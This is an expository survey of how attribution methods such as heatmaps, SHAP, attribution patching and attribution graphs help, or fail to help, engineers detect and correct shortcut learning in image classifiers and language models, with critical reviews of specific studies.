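This is a large change, but nearly half the students had thought of the snow without any explanation, and the two mistakes pointed to it. Also, no group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from being asked twice.

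Another experiment in the article used explanations to correct a model. A classifier had learned to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of test messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects, because it used details such as authors' names and message headers. Crowdworkers with no training in machine learning read LIME explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. This is stronger evidence than the husky study, because the researchers measured the improvement on new data. However, the experiment compared two ways of choosing which messages to explain, so it doesn't show whether a plain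 list of the classifier's most influential words would have worked as well.

In both experiments the researchers knew about the fault beforehand. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and others reported a fault that nobody had planted. They used *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes a network's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. For a network that told horses from cars, the resulting heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was much more common in one of the two classes. They also developed SpRAy, a tool that groups the heatmaps of many images by similarity so that a person can review a few typical patterns.

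Medicine has similar cases. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and others reported that networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. They used attributions as part of their investigation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which predicted the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

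Attributions have helped people find real faults, but published successes can't show how often a heatmap misses a shortcut or highlights something harmless. Measuring these rates requires experiments in which the researchers know which models are faulty and the participants do not.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built models with four kinds of fault: a learned shortcut, wrong labels in the training data, accidentally reset weights, and test images of a kind the model had never seen. The network with the shortcut had learned to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. It could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use them.

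The heatmaps highlighted the background in the bird and dog pictures. They helped much less in finding wrong labels, because a training image got a similar heatmap whether the network had learned it with the right label or the wrong one.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one with a shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people who saw the shortcut model said that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but they did not reject it as firmly as the models with other faults, which they rejected mainly because the predicted breeds were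 wrong.

Predictions are least useful for finding shortcuts, since a model with a shortcut can be right on every image that resembles its training data. The 2020 results for the gradient and SmoothGrad are therefore somewhat encouraging. But every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the same models without them. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people may rely less on predicted labels in tasks where they can't judge whether the labels are correct.

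The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a group without explanations and varied what people knew. Of its 200 participants, about half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes. *Influence functions* rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

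| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that no method was effective without a warning is right if the goal is to get people to reject the model. But in the third column, all three explanations lowered the rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference in each case. Influential examples seem to have made people doubt every model, since the sound one also got a 3. With SmoothGrad, the sound model kept its 4, so the heatmaps may have made people uneasy about the faulty model in particular without showing them what was wrong with it.

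A warning didn't lower the median any further for people with heatmaps. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Concept activation requires someone to name the concept first, so it suits a developer who wants to confirm a suspicion, not one who doesn't know what to look for.

The researchers also compared heatmaps by computer, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. For a network that relied on the tag to estimate the age of a patient's bones, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because heatmaps for a network that ignored the tag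 still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map when the tag was pasted into its images. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

### Shortcuts that are missing from the image

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag can't deliberately choose X-rays that contain it, and heatmaps of other X-rays may show nothing unusual. Let $b$ be the brightness of the corner where the tag would be, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $s$ be the part of the score that comes from the rest of the image. Suppose the network computes

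$$f=s+10\max(0,\;b-0.5)$$

A white tag with $b=0.9$ adds 4 to the score. In an X-ray without the tag, the corner is dark, say $b=0.1$. The slope at that value is zero, and painting the corner black doesn't change the score, so the gradient and any method that removes features by blacking them out give the corner an attribution of zero. This is correct for that image, but it doesn't show how adding a tag would change the score.

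The engineer therefore has to come across the tag by luck. If it appears in a share $q$ of the images and she inspects $n$ at random, her chance of seeing at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1% of the images contain a tag, someone who checks 50 heatmaps at random has about a 40% chance of seeing a tagged image, and needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Tools like SpRAy help because they can compute thousands of heatmaps, group similar ones, and show one example from each group.

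The limit is less strict if the absence of a feature is itself evidence. If most arthritis patients' X-rays have the tag, a network may use an empty corner as evidence of a healthy knee. With a tagged X-ray as the reference input, the formula above would give the corner of an untagged one a value of −4.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found evidence that heatmaps do contain information about whether a network relied on a shortcut. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to detect this from a heatmap alone. For each of three artefacts in images of simple computer-drawn shapes, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for the final test, where guessing would be right half the time.

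| Image behind the heatmap | Square in the corner | Vertical stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's class, artefact present | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| Shortcut's class, artefact absent | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| Other classes, artefact absent | 59% | 69% | 61% |

The middle row shows that a heatmap can contain traces of a shortcut that isn't in the image, at least for the class that the shortcut usually accompanied. Heatmaps for other classes contained much less of this information. Cardozo and colleagues think people often can't see it, which would explain why Adebayo and colleagues' participants had so much trouble.

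However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks, half of them with exactly the artefact it was looking for. The engineer, with one network and no list of suspected faults, lacks that advantage. The result shows that better tools could get more information out of heatmaps, but not that anyone can yet use heatmaps to find an unfamiliar fault.

### Watermarks and salience

When a heatmap highlights a watermark, the engineer has to decide what that means. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned about a watermark or simply on the watermark standing out.

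The researchers used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a watermark made of a translucent white logo with text. In the *confounded* setting, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue to the animal. In the *balanced* setting, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third setting, the training images had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks per setting, using five random starting points for each of five ways of splitting the data.

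They first checked that the networks had learned what was intended. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage. Here, this is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so random guessing would score 50.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
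| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks did best on images like those they had trained on, but lost 13 points when the watermark no longer helped. The balanced networks' scores hardly varied. Comparing scores on the three test sets could therefore have revealed the shortcut without a heatmap.

For the attributions, Clark and colleagues made two versions of every test image, one with the watermark and one without. They applied five methods with their default settings: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which passes a modified gradient back through the network. They measured the *relative importance of the watermark*:

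$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average absolute attribution per pixel of the watermark}}{\text{average absolute attribution per pixel of the whole image}}$$

An RIW of 2 means that pixels in the watermark's area get twice the average importance. RIW was around 2 in all three settings when the watermark was present, and around 1 when it was absent. If attributions reflected what the network had learned, RIW should have been high for the confounded networks and clearly lower for the others.

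The researchers then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that each factor accounts for. Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. The training setting accounted for only 2% to 3% between confounded and balanced networks, the comparison that matters most for finding shortcuts. It accounted for 8% to 31% when the researchers included the networks trained without watermarks, because the watermark had the highest importance in those networks, even though it was absent from their training data.

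Two baselines that never used the network, an edge-detection filter and the raw brightness of the image, also gave the watermark more weight when it was present. A highlighted watermark is therefore very weak evidence of a shortcut, because a harmless watermark would be highlighted too. The horse watermark was a clue to the class, but a similar heatmap could have appeared even if it had not been.

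A second experiment, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a mark. Again, the attributions mostly depended on the lightness of the test image, not on whether lightness had been a clue during training. Deconvolution, however, correctly gave lightness more importance in darkened and brightened images only when it had been a clue.

### What the watermark experiment leaves open

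A network can use a watermark without taking it as evidence about the animal. Suppose one pixel shows a dog's ear under the watermark, so its brightness is $p_1=s+w$, where $s$ is the ear and $w$ is what the watermark adds. A second pixel shows the watermark on a black background, so $p_2=w$. Compare two networks:

$$f_{\text{clean}}=p_1-p_2=s,\qquad f_{\text{shortcut}}=p_1+p_2=s+2w$$

The clean network subtracts the watermark to recover the ear. The second pixel is unrelated to the animal, but the network depends on it, so a faithful attribution has to give it a score. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. Clark and colleagues stress that removing suppressors would be a mistake, since it could make the model worse. Attributions alone can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut.

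The example also shows that dropping the signs of attributions can hide the difference between the two networks. With a black image as the reference, the watermark adds $+w$ and $-w$ to the attributions of the two pixels in the clean network, and $+w$ to both in the other. The sums, 0 and $2w$, correctly distinguish the networks. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which makes the sum $2w$ for both. They did this to measure importance in general, not importance for one class, and many published heatmaps drop the sign as well. An engineer who summed the signed attributions over the watermark might be able to tell a confounded network from a balanced one, but the experiment didn't test this.

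Clark and colleagues also repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and so did Integrated Gradients for confounded and balanced networks. This makes sense for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because a white watermark is far from their default all-zero reference under the original code and close to it under the inverted one. A different reference might reduce the effect. Clark and colleagues point out that the defaults often follow the recommendations of the methods' own developers, and that the LRP settings matched those used in the horse discovery. They add that people can only tune a method to highlight the right feature if they already know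 which feature that is.

The high importance in the third setting may not be an error either. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half the test images had a watermark, and to 84.7 when the watermarks were mostly on dogs. The unfamiliar mark evidently changed the networks' scores, probably towards "cat", so explanations that highlighted it may have been faithful. Clark and colleagues compared attributions with the watermark's role in training rather than with how far it moved each network's score.

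This objection is weak for the balanced networks, whose AUROC hardly depended on watermarks. The 2% to 3% figure may understate how much they differ from the confounded networks, because it pools images with and without the watermark. Training would probably account for more of the variation among watermarked images alone. But even among those images, the two distributions were hard to tell apart by eye for four of the five methods. The experiment used one standard type of network, and other types may behave differently. Until somebody shows that they do, developers who see a highlighted watermark should test whether the network depends on it.

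### Correcting the model

Once the engineer has confirmed that the network relies on the tag, the simplest correction is to crop or paint over the tag in every training image and retrain. This is harder when the shortcut is a background, or a scanner's effect on the whole image. Researchers have therefore built attributions into the training itself. Andrew Ross and others proposed this in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". In a simplified form, the network minimises

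$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_i m_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network loses points for having a steep slope at the marked pixels.

As with the refused applicant, a flat slope doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature. A network trained under this penalty will tend to have clean gradient heatmaps whether or not it still uses the shortcut, so the engineer has to check the correction by adding and removing the tag.

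Delzer and Bender compared five newer ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. Four of them need *group labels*, which record each image's class and whether the image contains the shortcut.

| Method | How it corrects the network | Based on explanations? | Needs group labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFKD | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | Yes | No |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the shortcut inside the network | Yes | Yes |
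| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal values | Yes | Yes |
| Group DRO | Trains for the group with the largest error | No | Yes |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | No | Yes |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds examples that the training data lack. If removing a watermark changes the model's prediction from "horse" to "car", for instance, CFKD adds a picture of a horse without the watermark, labelled "horse". The two ClArC methods look for the direction in which the network's internal values move when an artefact such as the watermark is present, then penalise or remove that direction.

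Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using few images and a very strong link between shortcut and class, including in the data used to choose settings. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistent. For each method that needs group labels, they also tested labels from SpRAy in place of the true ones. SpRAy worked less well with complex features and with very small groups.

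Small groups cause problems even when the labels are right. Suppose a validation set has 100 images and the shortcut agrees with the class in 98 of them. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 98%. Only the other two images can reveal that it relies on the shortcut, and accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that the lack of such cases made choosing between models or settings unreliable.

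Clark and colleagues advise caution about workflows built on attributions, while Delzer and Bender report good results from explanation-based correction. These findings are compatible because Delzer and Bender planted the shortcuts themselves, so their comparison starts after the step that Clark and colleagues question. Their most consistent method also uses counterfactuals, which Clark and colleagues did not test. The two studies are most alike in using LRP heatmaps to sort images, and both give reasons to doubt that use.

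Heatmaps driven by salience could even be good enough for sorting images into groups, since the tool only has to detect which images contain the watermark. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, RIW showed that quite clearly, but it couldn't show whether the network relied on the watermark. The disagreement is about earlier successes, which Delzer and Bender accept as evidence that explanations uncover hidden faults. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine whether the features highlighted in those cases were simply the most visible ones.

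### What attributions add to simpler checks

Some researchers in AI safety doubt that attributions are worth an engineer's time. They argue that an attribution only shows which parts of an input the model responded to, so it is little help in predicting what the model will do with very different inputs. In their view, an engineer could learn the same things by testing the model on a range of cases and noting which features go with which behaviour.

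These critics cite a benchmark in which a small planted trigger controlled a network's decision. Nearly all of the 16 attribution methods tested produced maps further from the correct one than a blank map was. But a heatmap can have a larger error than a blank map and still be useful. If a trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, a blank map has an average error of 0.01. A heatmap that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint 0.02 has an error of about 0.02, although a person would find the trigger at once. The critics have stronger evidence in a comparison with plain examples. According to the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, a large study by Giang Nguyen and others found that attributions helped users no more than showing them the most similar training images.

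The critics do accept one success. Daniel Ziegler and others showed in 2022 that attributions for single words could help people rewrite a text so that a language classifier misclassified it. This method does find faults, but it took a lot of human work and only found failures on texts close to the original.

In the husky study, sorting the results by background would have given an engineer good reason to suspect the snow without LIME. The classifier was right on all eight photographs in which the background matched the usual pattern and wrong on both in which it did not. If the two mistakes had fallen at random among the ten photographs, the chance of their landing on exactly those two would have been 1 in 45. But the engineer would have had to think of sorting by background, and someone who tries dozens of groupings will find a few suspicious ones by chance. This kind of subgroup analysis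 also needs enough unusual cases, which a dataset with a strong shortcut may not contain.

Adding or removing the feature avoids that problem, because the engineer creates the unusual cases herself. This is easy with a tag but hard with snow, because a badly edited background may itself change the prediction. The edited image also has to differ from the original in only one respect, or the result will be as ambiguous as the original photograph.

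Attributions are most useful for suggesting which groups to compare and which edits to try. It makes sense for the engineer with the knee X-rays to start by testing the network on images from another hospital, because a drop in accuracy would show that something is wrong even if she has no idea what. She could then look at heatmaps of images from both hospitals, including ones the network got right, and list whatever stands out, which may include the tag, a metal implant and the edge of the X-ray plate. Pasting the tag into a few hundred healthy knees takes minutes and will show whether it changes the network's predictions.

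## Local explanations of language models

An image classifier returns one score for "arthritis", so an engineer knows which number a heatmap explains. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. To explain an answer, an engineer first has to choose a number to represent it, and different choices can lead to different explanations.

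For short answers, the number to be explained can be the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as "yes" and "no". Longer answers need a rule that turns them into a number, and *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user choose one, such as whether the answer contains "no". The tool requests ten answers to each altered prompt and explains the share that satisfy the rule. If the true share is one half, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.16, so the tool needs many altered prompts before chance differences average out.

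*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that removes passages from a request for code and measures how similar the entire new output is to the original. A high score means that a passage influenced the code, but not necessarily that it made the code correct. If an outdated instruction causes a bug, removing it changes the code a lot, so the instruction gets a high score.

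### Words and passages of the prompt

A request of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ possible combinations of tokens to keep or remove, far too many to test. Grouping the tokens into eight passages reduces this to 256 combinations. The grouping also affects what people can learn from the explanation. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, a prompt describes a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare and a customer who doesn't want to eat raw meat. GPT-4o-mini correctly advises against the restaurant. Attributions to whole sentences highlighted the two relevant sentences. After the user split these into phrases such as "signature and only dish", the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

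That score measures how much the answer changes per word as the tool removes the highest-rated text. Short phrases have an advantage because the tool can remove the decisive words without the rest of the sentence. The higher score therefore shows that the new explanation located those words more precisely, not that the first one was wrong. Boyle and colleagues also conclude that the model reasoned correctly, but the attributions only show that its answer depended on the right phrases. A more direct test would be to change "only dish" to "best-known dish" and see whether the model recommends the restaurant.

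Removing a word can also change what the remaining words mean. If the tool deletes "don't" from "I don't want to eat raw meat", the customer now appears to want raw meat. The score for "don't" then reflects the difference between a customer who doesn't want raw meat and one who does, rather than one whose taste is unknown. Deleting the whole phrase avoids this but can leave a broken sentence of a kind that is rare in the training data, like the blacked-out brain scans.

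A score of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns an empty list when no files match, and that requirement gets a score of zero. Vitale and colleagues point out that this could mean the model ignored the requirement, or that it would have written the same code without it. The programmer can find out which by running the code on an empty folder.

One test of FeatureSHAP inserted irrelevant sentences into prompts, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. It kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same, so the correct score for the inserted sentence was close to zero. FeatureSHAP's average scores were between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scores. A harder version used passages from other programming tasks and compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which guessed the scores from the prompt and the output.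 FeatureSHAP was significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the average scores were close, and GPT-5-mini's were lower in three. The tests show that FeatureSHAP rarely gives credit to irrelevant text, but they don't measure whether it divides credit correctly among the relevant passages.

The evidence from users consists mostly of opinions. Vitale and colleagues asked 37 software engineers and researchers from their own academic network to rate six highlighted examples. The participants found the highlights meaningful and felt more confident in judging the model's output. But Vitale and colleagues did not measure whether participants accepted good code and rejected bad code more often, and they had no comparison group without highlights. To assess faithfulness, they asked whether the highlighted parts were the most important ones, but this tests plausibility. In Boyle and colleagues'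 study, four experts preferred explanations with hand-made segments in 64% of comparisons with two automatic methods, but this preference does not show how well they understood the model.

### Estimating the effect of an internal component

Researchers who can look inside a model can ask which of its parts produced an answer. These parts include *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons. As the model processes a prompt, each part computes a list of numbers called its *activation*.

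A good model completes the prompt "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Ann". In a second prompt, Ann gives the drink instead, so the answer becomes "Tom". $M$ is the logit of "Ann" minus the logit of "Tom" on the first prompt. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one attention head's activation with the one from the second prompt, recomputes everything after it and records the change in $M$. A large drop shows that the head carried information about who gave the drink.

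Each swap takes a separate run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a language model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If $a$ is the activation on the first prompt and $a'$ the one on the second, then

$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a)\;\approx\;\nabla_a M\cdot(a'-a)$$

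The left side is the true effect of the swap. The right side multiplies each change in the activation by the slope of $M$ in that direction and adds up the results. Suppose a head's activation has two numbers that change by −1 and +2, with slopes of 3 and 0.5. The estimate is $3\times(-1)+0.5\times2=-2$, so the swap should lower $M$ by about 2. Computing these estimates for every component takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

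The estimate is good if $M$ is nearly linear between the two activations. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways it can miss an important component. One occurs when attention is *saturated*. Suppose a head's attention to a word is $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $M$ is ten times that attention. At $a=5$ the attention is 99%, and the slope of $M$ is only 0.066. If the swap moves $a$ to −5, the estimated effect is −0.66 but the true effect is −9.87. This is the same problem as the refused applicant's zero gradient.

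The other error occurs when a component has two large effects that nearly cancel. If it adds 10 to $M$ directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, the true effect is 1. An estimate that overestimates only the second effect by 10% gives $10-9.9=0.1$. Kramár and colleagues reduce these errors by recomputing attention before applying the gradient, and by blocking one layer at a time so that the two effects don't always cancel.

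### How large the errors are

Early evidence was mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found attribution patching useful for identifying which connections in a model matter, but its estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as the true effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in attribution patching's estimates for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects and was generally highest when models recalled facts. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

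Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the part of the network that comes after the component. Earlier corrections used the curvature at the component itself, which was almost unrelated to the curvature that mattered. Zhang and Wang instead compute the curvature of the whole remaining network in the direction of the swap. They use it to calculate a score that flags doubtful estimates, and to correct the error. On the task with names, a five-step version of the correction cut the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4%, but on factual recall it cut the error only from 53% to 49%.

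The correction needs at least two backward passes per component, whereas an exact swap needs one forward run, so a researcher who has flagged a head as doubtful may as well swap it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses exact swaps to correct other estimates. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign, so if a representative sample of neurons shows a median error of 0.02, one can add 0.02 to every unchecked estimate. For Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. Each component also tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task. On factual completion, corrections learned from a few measured prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

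Even exact swaps have limits. If two heads do the same job, swapping either one alone changes little, just as removing one requirement changed nothing for the lenient lender. The effect also depends on the second prompt, which serves as the reference input. For example, swapping in a head's activation from the prompt where Ann gives the drink tests what the head contributes to telling the two people apart, but not whether it helps the model expect a name at all.

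### SHAP on autoencoder features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are internal to the model rather than parts of its input. Many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

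Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify which of these features matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, and short film reviews. They trained a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts from the features whether a review is positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Then they increased the activation of one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured how much this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

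Researchers compared the average SHAP value of each of 116 features with the feature's measured effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the features in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation between the two orders.

| Probe | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The correlations for size are modest but statistically significant, while those for direction are not distinguishable from zero. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with each other much more closely for the neural probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their agreement was therefore not evidence that they had found the features with the largest effects.

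Averaging probably explains part of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation in the reviews being explained, and $\mu_j$ is its average in the reference reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the two averages differ mostly by chance. With a weight of 2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.52, a feature that pushes towards "positive" gets −0.04. A different random set of reference reviews could have made it +0.04. The probe's plain weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the measured effects.

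SHAP values for single reviews avoid the averaging, but their correlation with direction was still only 0.09 to 0.14. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, a changed feature got a higher SHAP score than an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that expressed the opinion, this fell to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They suspect this is because a deletion changes many features slightly.

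The experiment tests SHAP and the probe together, because SHAP explained the probe while the effects were measured in GPT-2. A probe can rely on information that GPT-2 represents but doesn't use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", so SHAP could describe the probe correctly and still fail this test. The results also come from one small model, one layer and one task. They are a good reason not to treat an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model, but they are weaker evidence about SHAP itself.

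### Attribution graphs

A list of important features doesn't show how they work together. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that traces chains of features from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

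They first train a *replacement model*, in which interpretable features take over the work of the original's neurons. For one prompt, they then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 2. Adding up all incoming arrows gives the input to that feature, so each node has its own small feature attribution.

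When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the longer path in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, and highlighting words in the prompt could not have provided it.

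Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call a biased sample. Even in those cases, the findings cover only a small part of what the model does.

The graphs show what information moved between words but not why, because the method takes the original model's attention as given. For example, when a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph gives "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the output mainly by directing attention. Some of the computation also ends up in *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. The researchers then prune the graph, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

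The replacement model can also work differently from the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set left out the easiest cases, because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add the replacement's remaining errors back in so that its output matches the original's exactly. Since this correction guarantees the match, the match doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

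Changing features and observing the effects is a better check on the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found the effects generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Part of this agreement is also guaranteed, because the procedure fixes some earlier activations at the values the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research. Free software called *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, draws the graphs for other models and lets users test them by changing features, so people outside Anthropic can now check a particular graph. Nobody has yet shown how often a convincing-looking graph fails such a test on randomly chosen prompts.

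### A filter or the final evidence

Attribution patching works best as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effects, then swap their activations one component at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Overestimating a component's effect adds one unnecessary run, but underestimating it can cause them to miss an important component. To look for such misses, they swap random groups of the remaining components. If each group contains half of them, the chance that ten groups all leave out a particular component with a large effect is about 1 in 1,000. Even when a group includes that component, its effect could go unnoticed if others in the group cancel it.

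Researchers can use an attribution graph to choose which features to suppress or replace. Similarly, a programmer can use a highlighted prompt to choose which passage to delete before asking for the code again. In both cases, a poor attribution wastes time or causes them to miss something, but they base their conclusions on the result of the test.

An attribution becomes the final evidence when nobody checks it by intervening on the model. Researchers who average estimates over thousands of prompts may check only a few for practical reasons. A paper may also present a graph without an intervention, or a company may attach highlights to an answer for someone who can't query the model again. Errors of 50% may be tolerable when attributions are only used to choose which components to test, since many important components will still rank near the top. They matter much more when a reader takes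 the numbers as a description of the model.

### Training the model to be interpretable

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs offer an alternative for such cases. The team, which includes Julius Adebayo, who proposed the early sanity checks for saliency maps, argues that post-hoc methods are hard to trust because the models they explain were not trained to be explained. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts just before the output. To train it, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unlabelled remainder, so no separate method has to estimate the contributions. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

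Steerling-8B's training also deals with the problem of removed words. The model learned to write by filling in text in which a marker for "no information here" had replaced some of the tokens. Replacing "don't" with that marker indicates that a word is missing, so the customer's sentence doesn't automatically become a request for raw meat. The model may still guess the missing word, but its training included many such gaps.

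Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also report that adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and that this loss didn't grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. These are the developers' own results, and their largest model is small compared with leading models.

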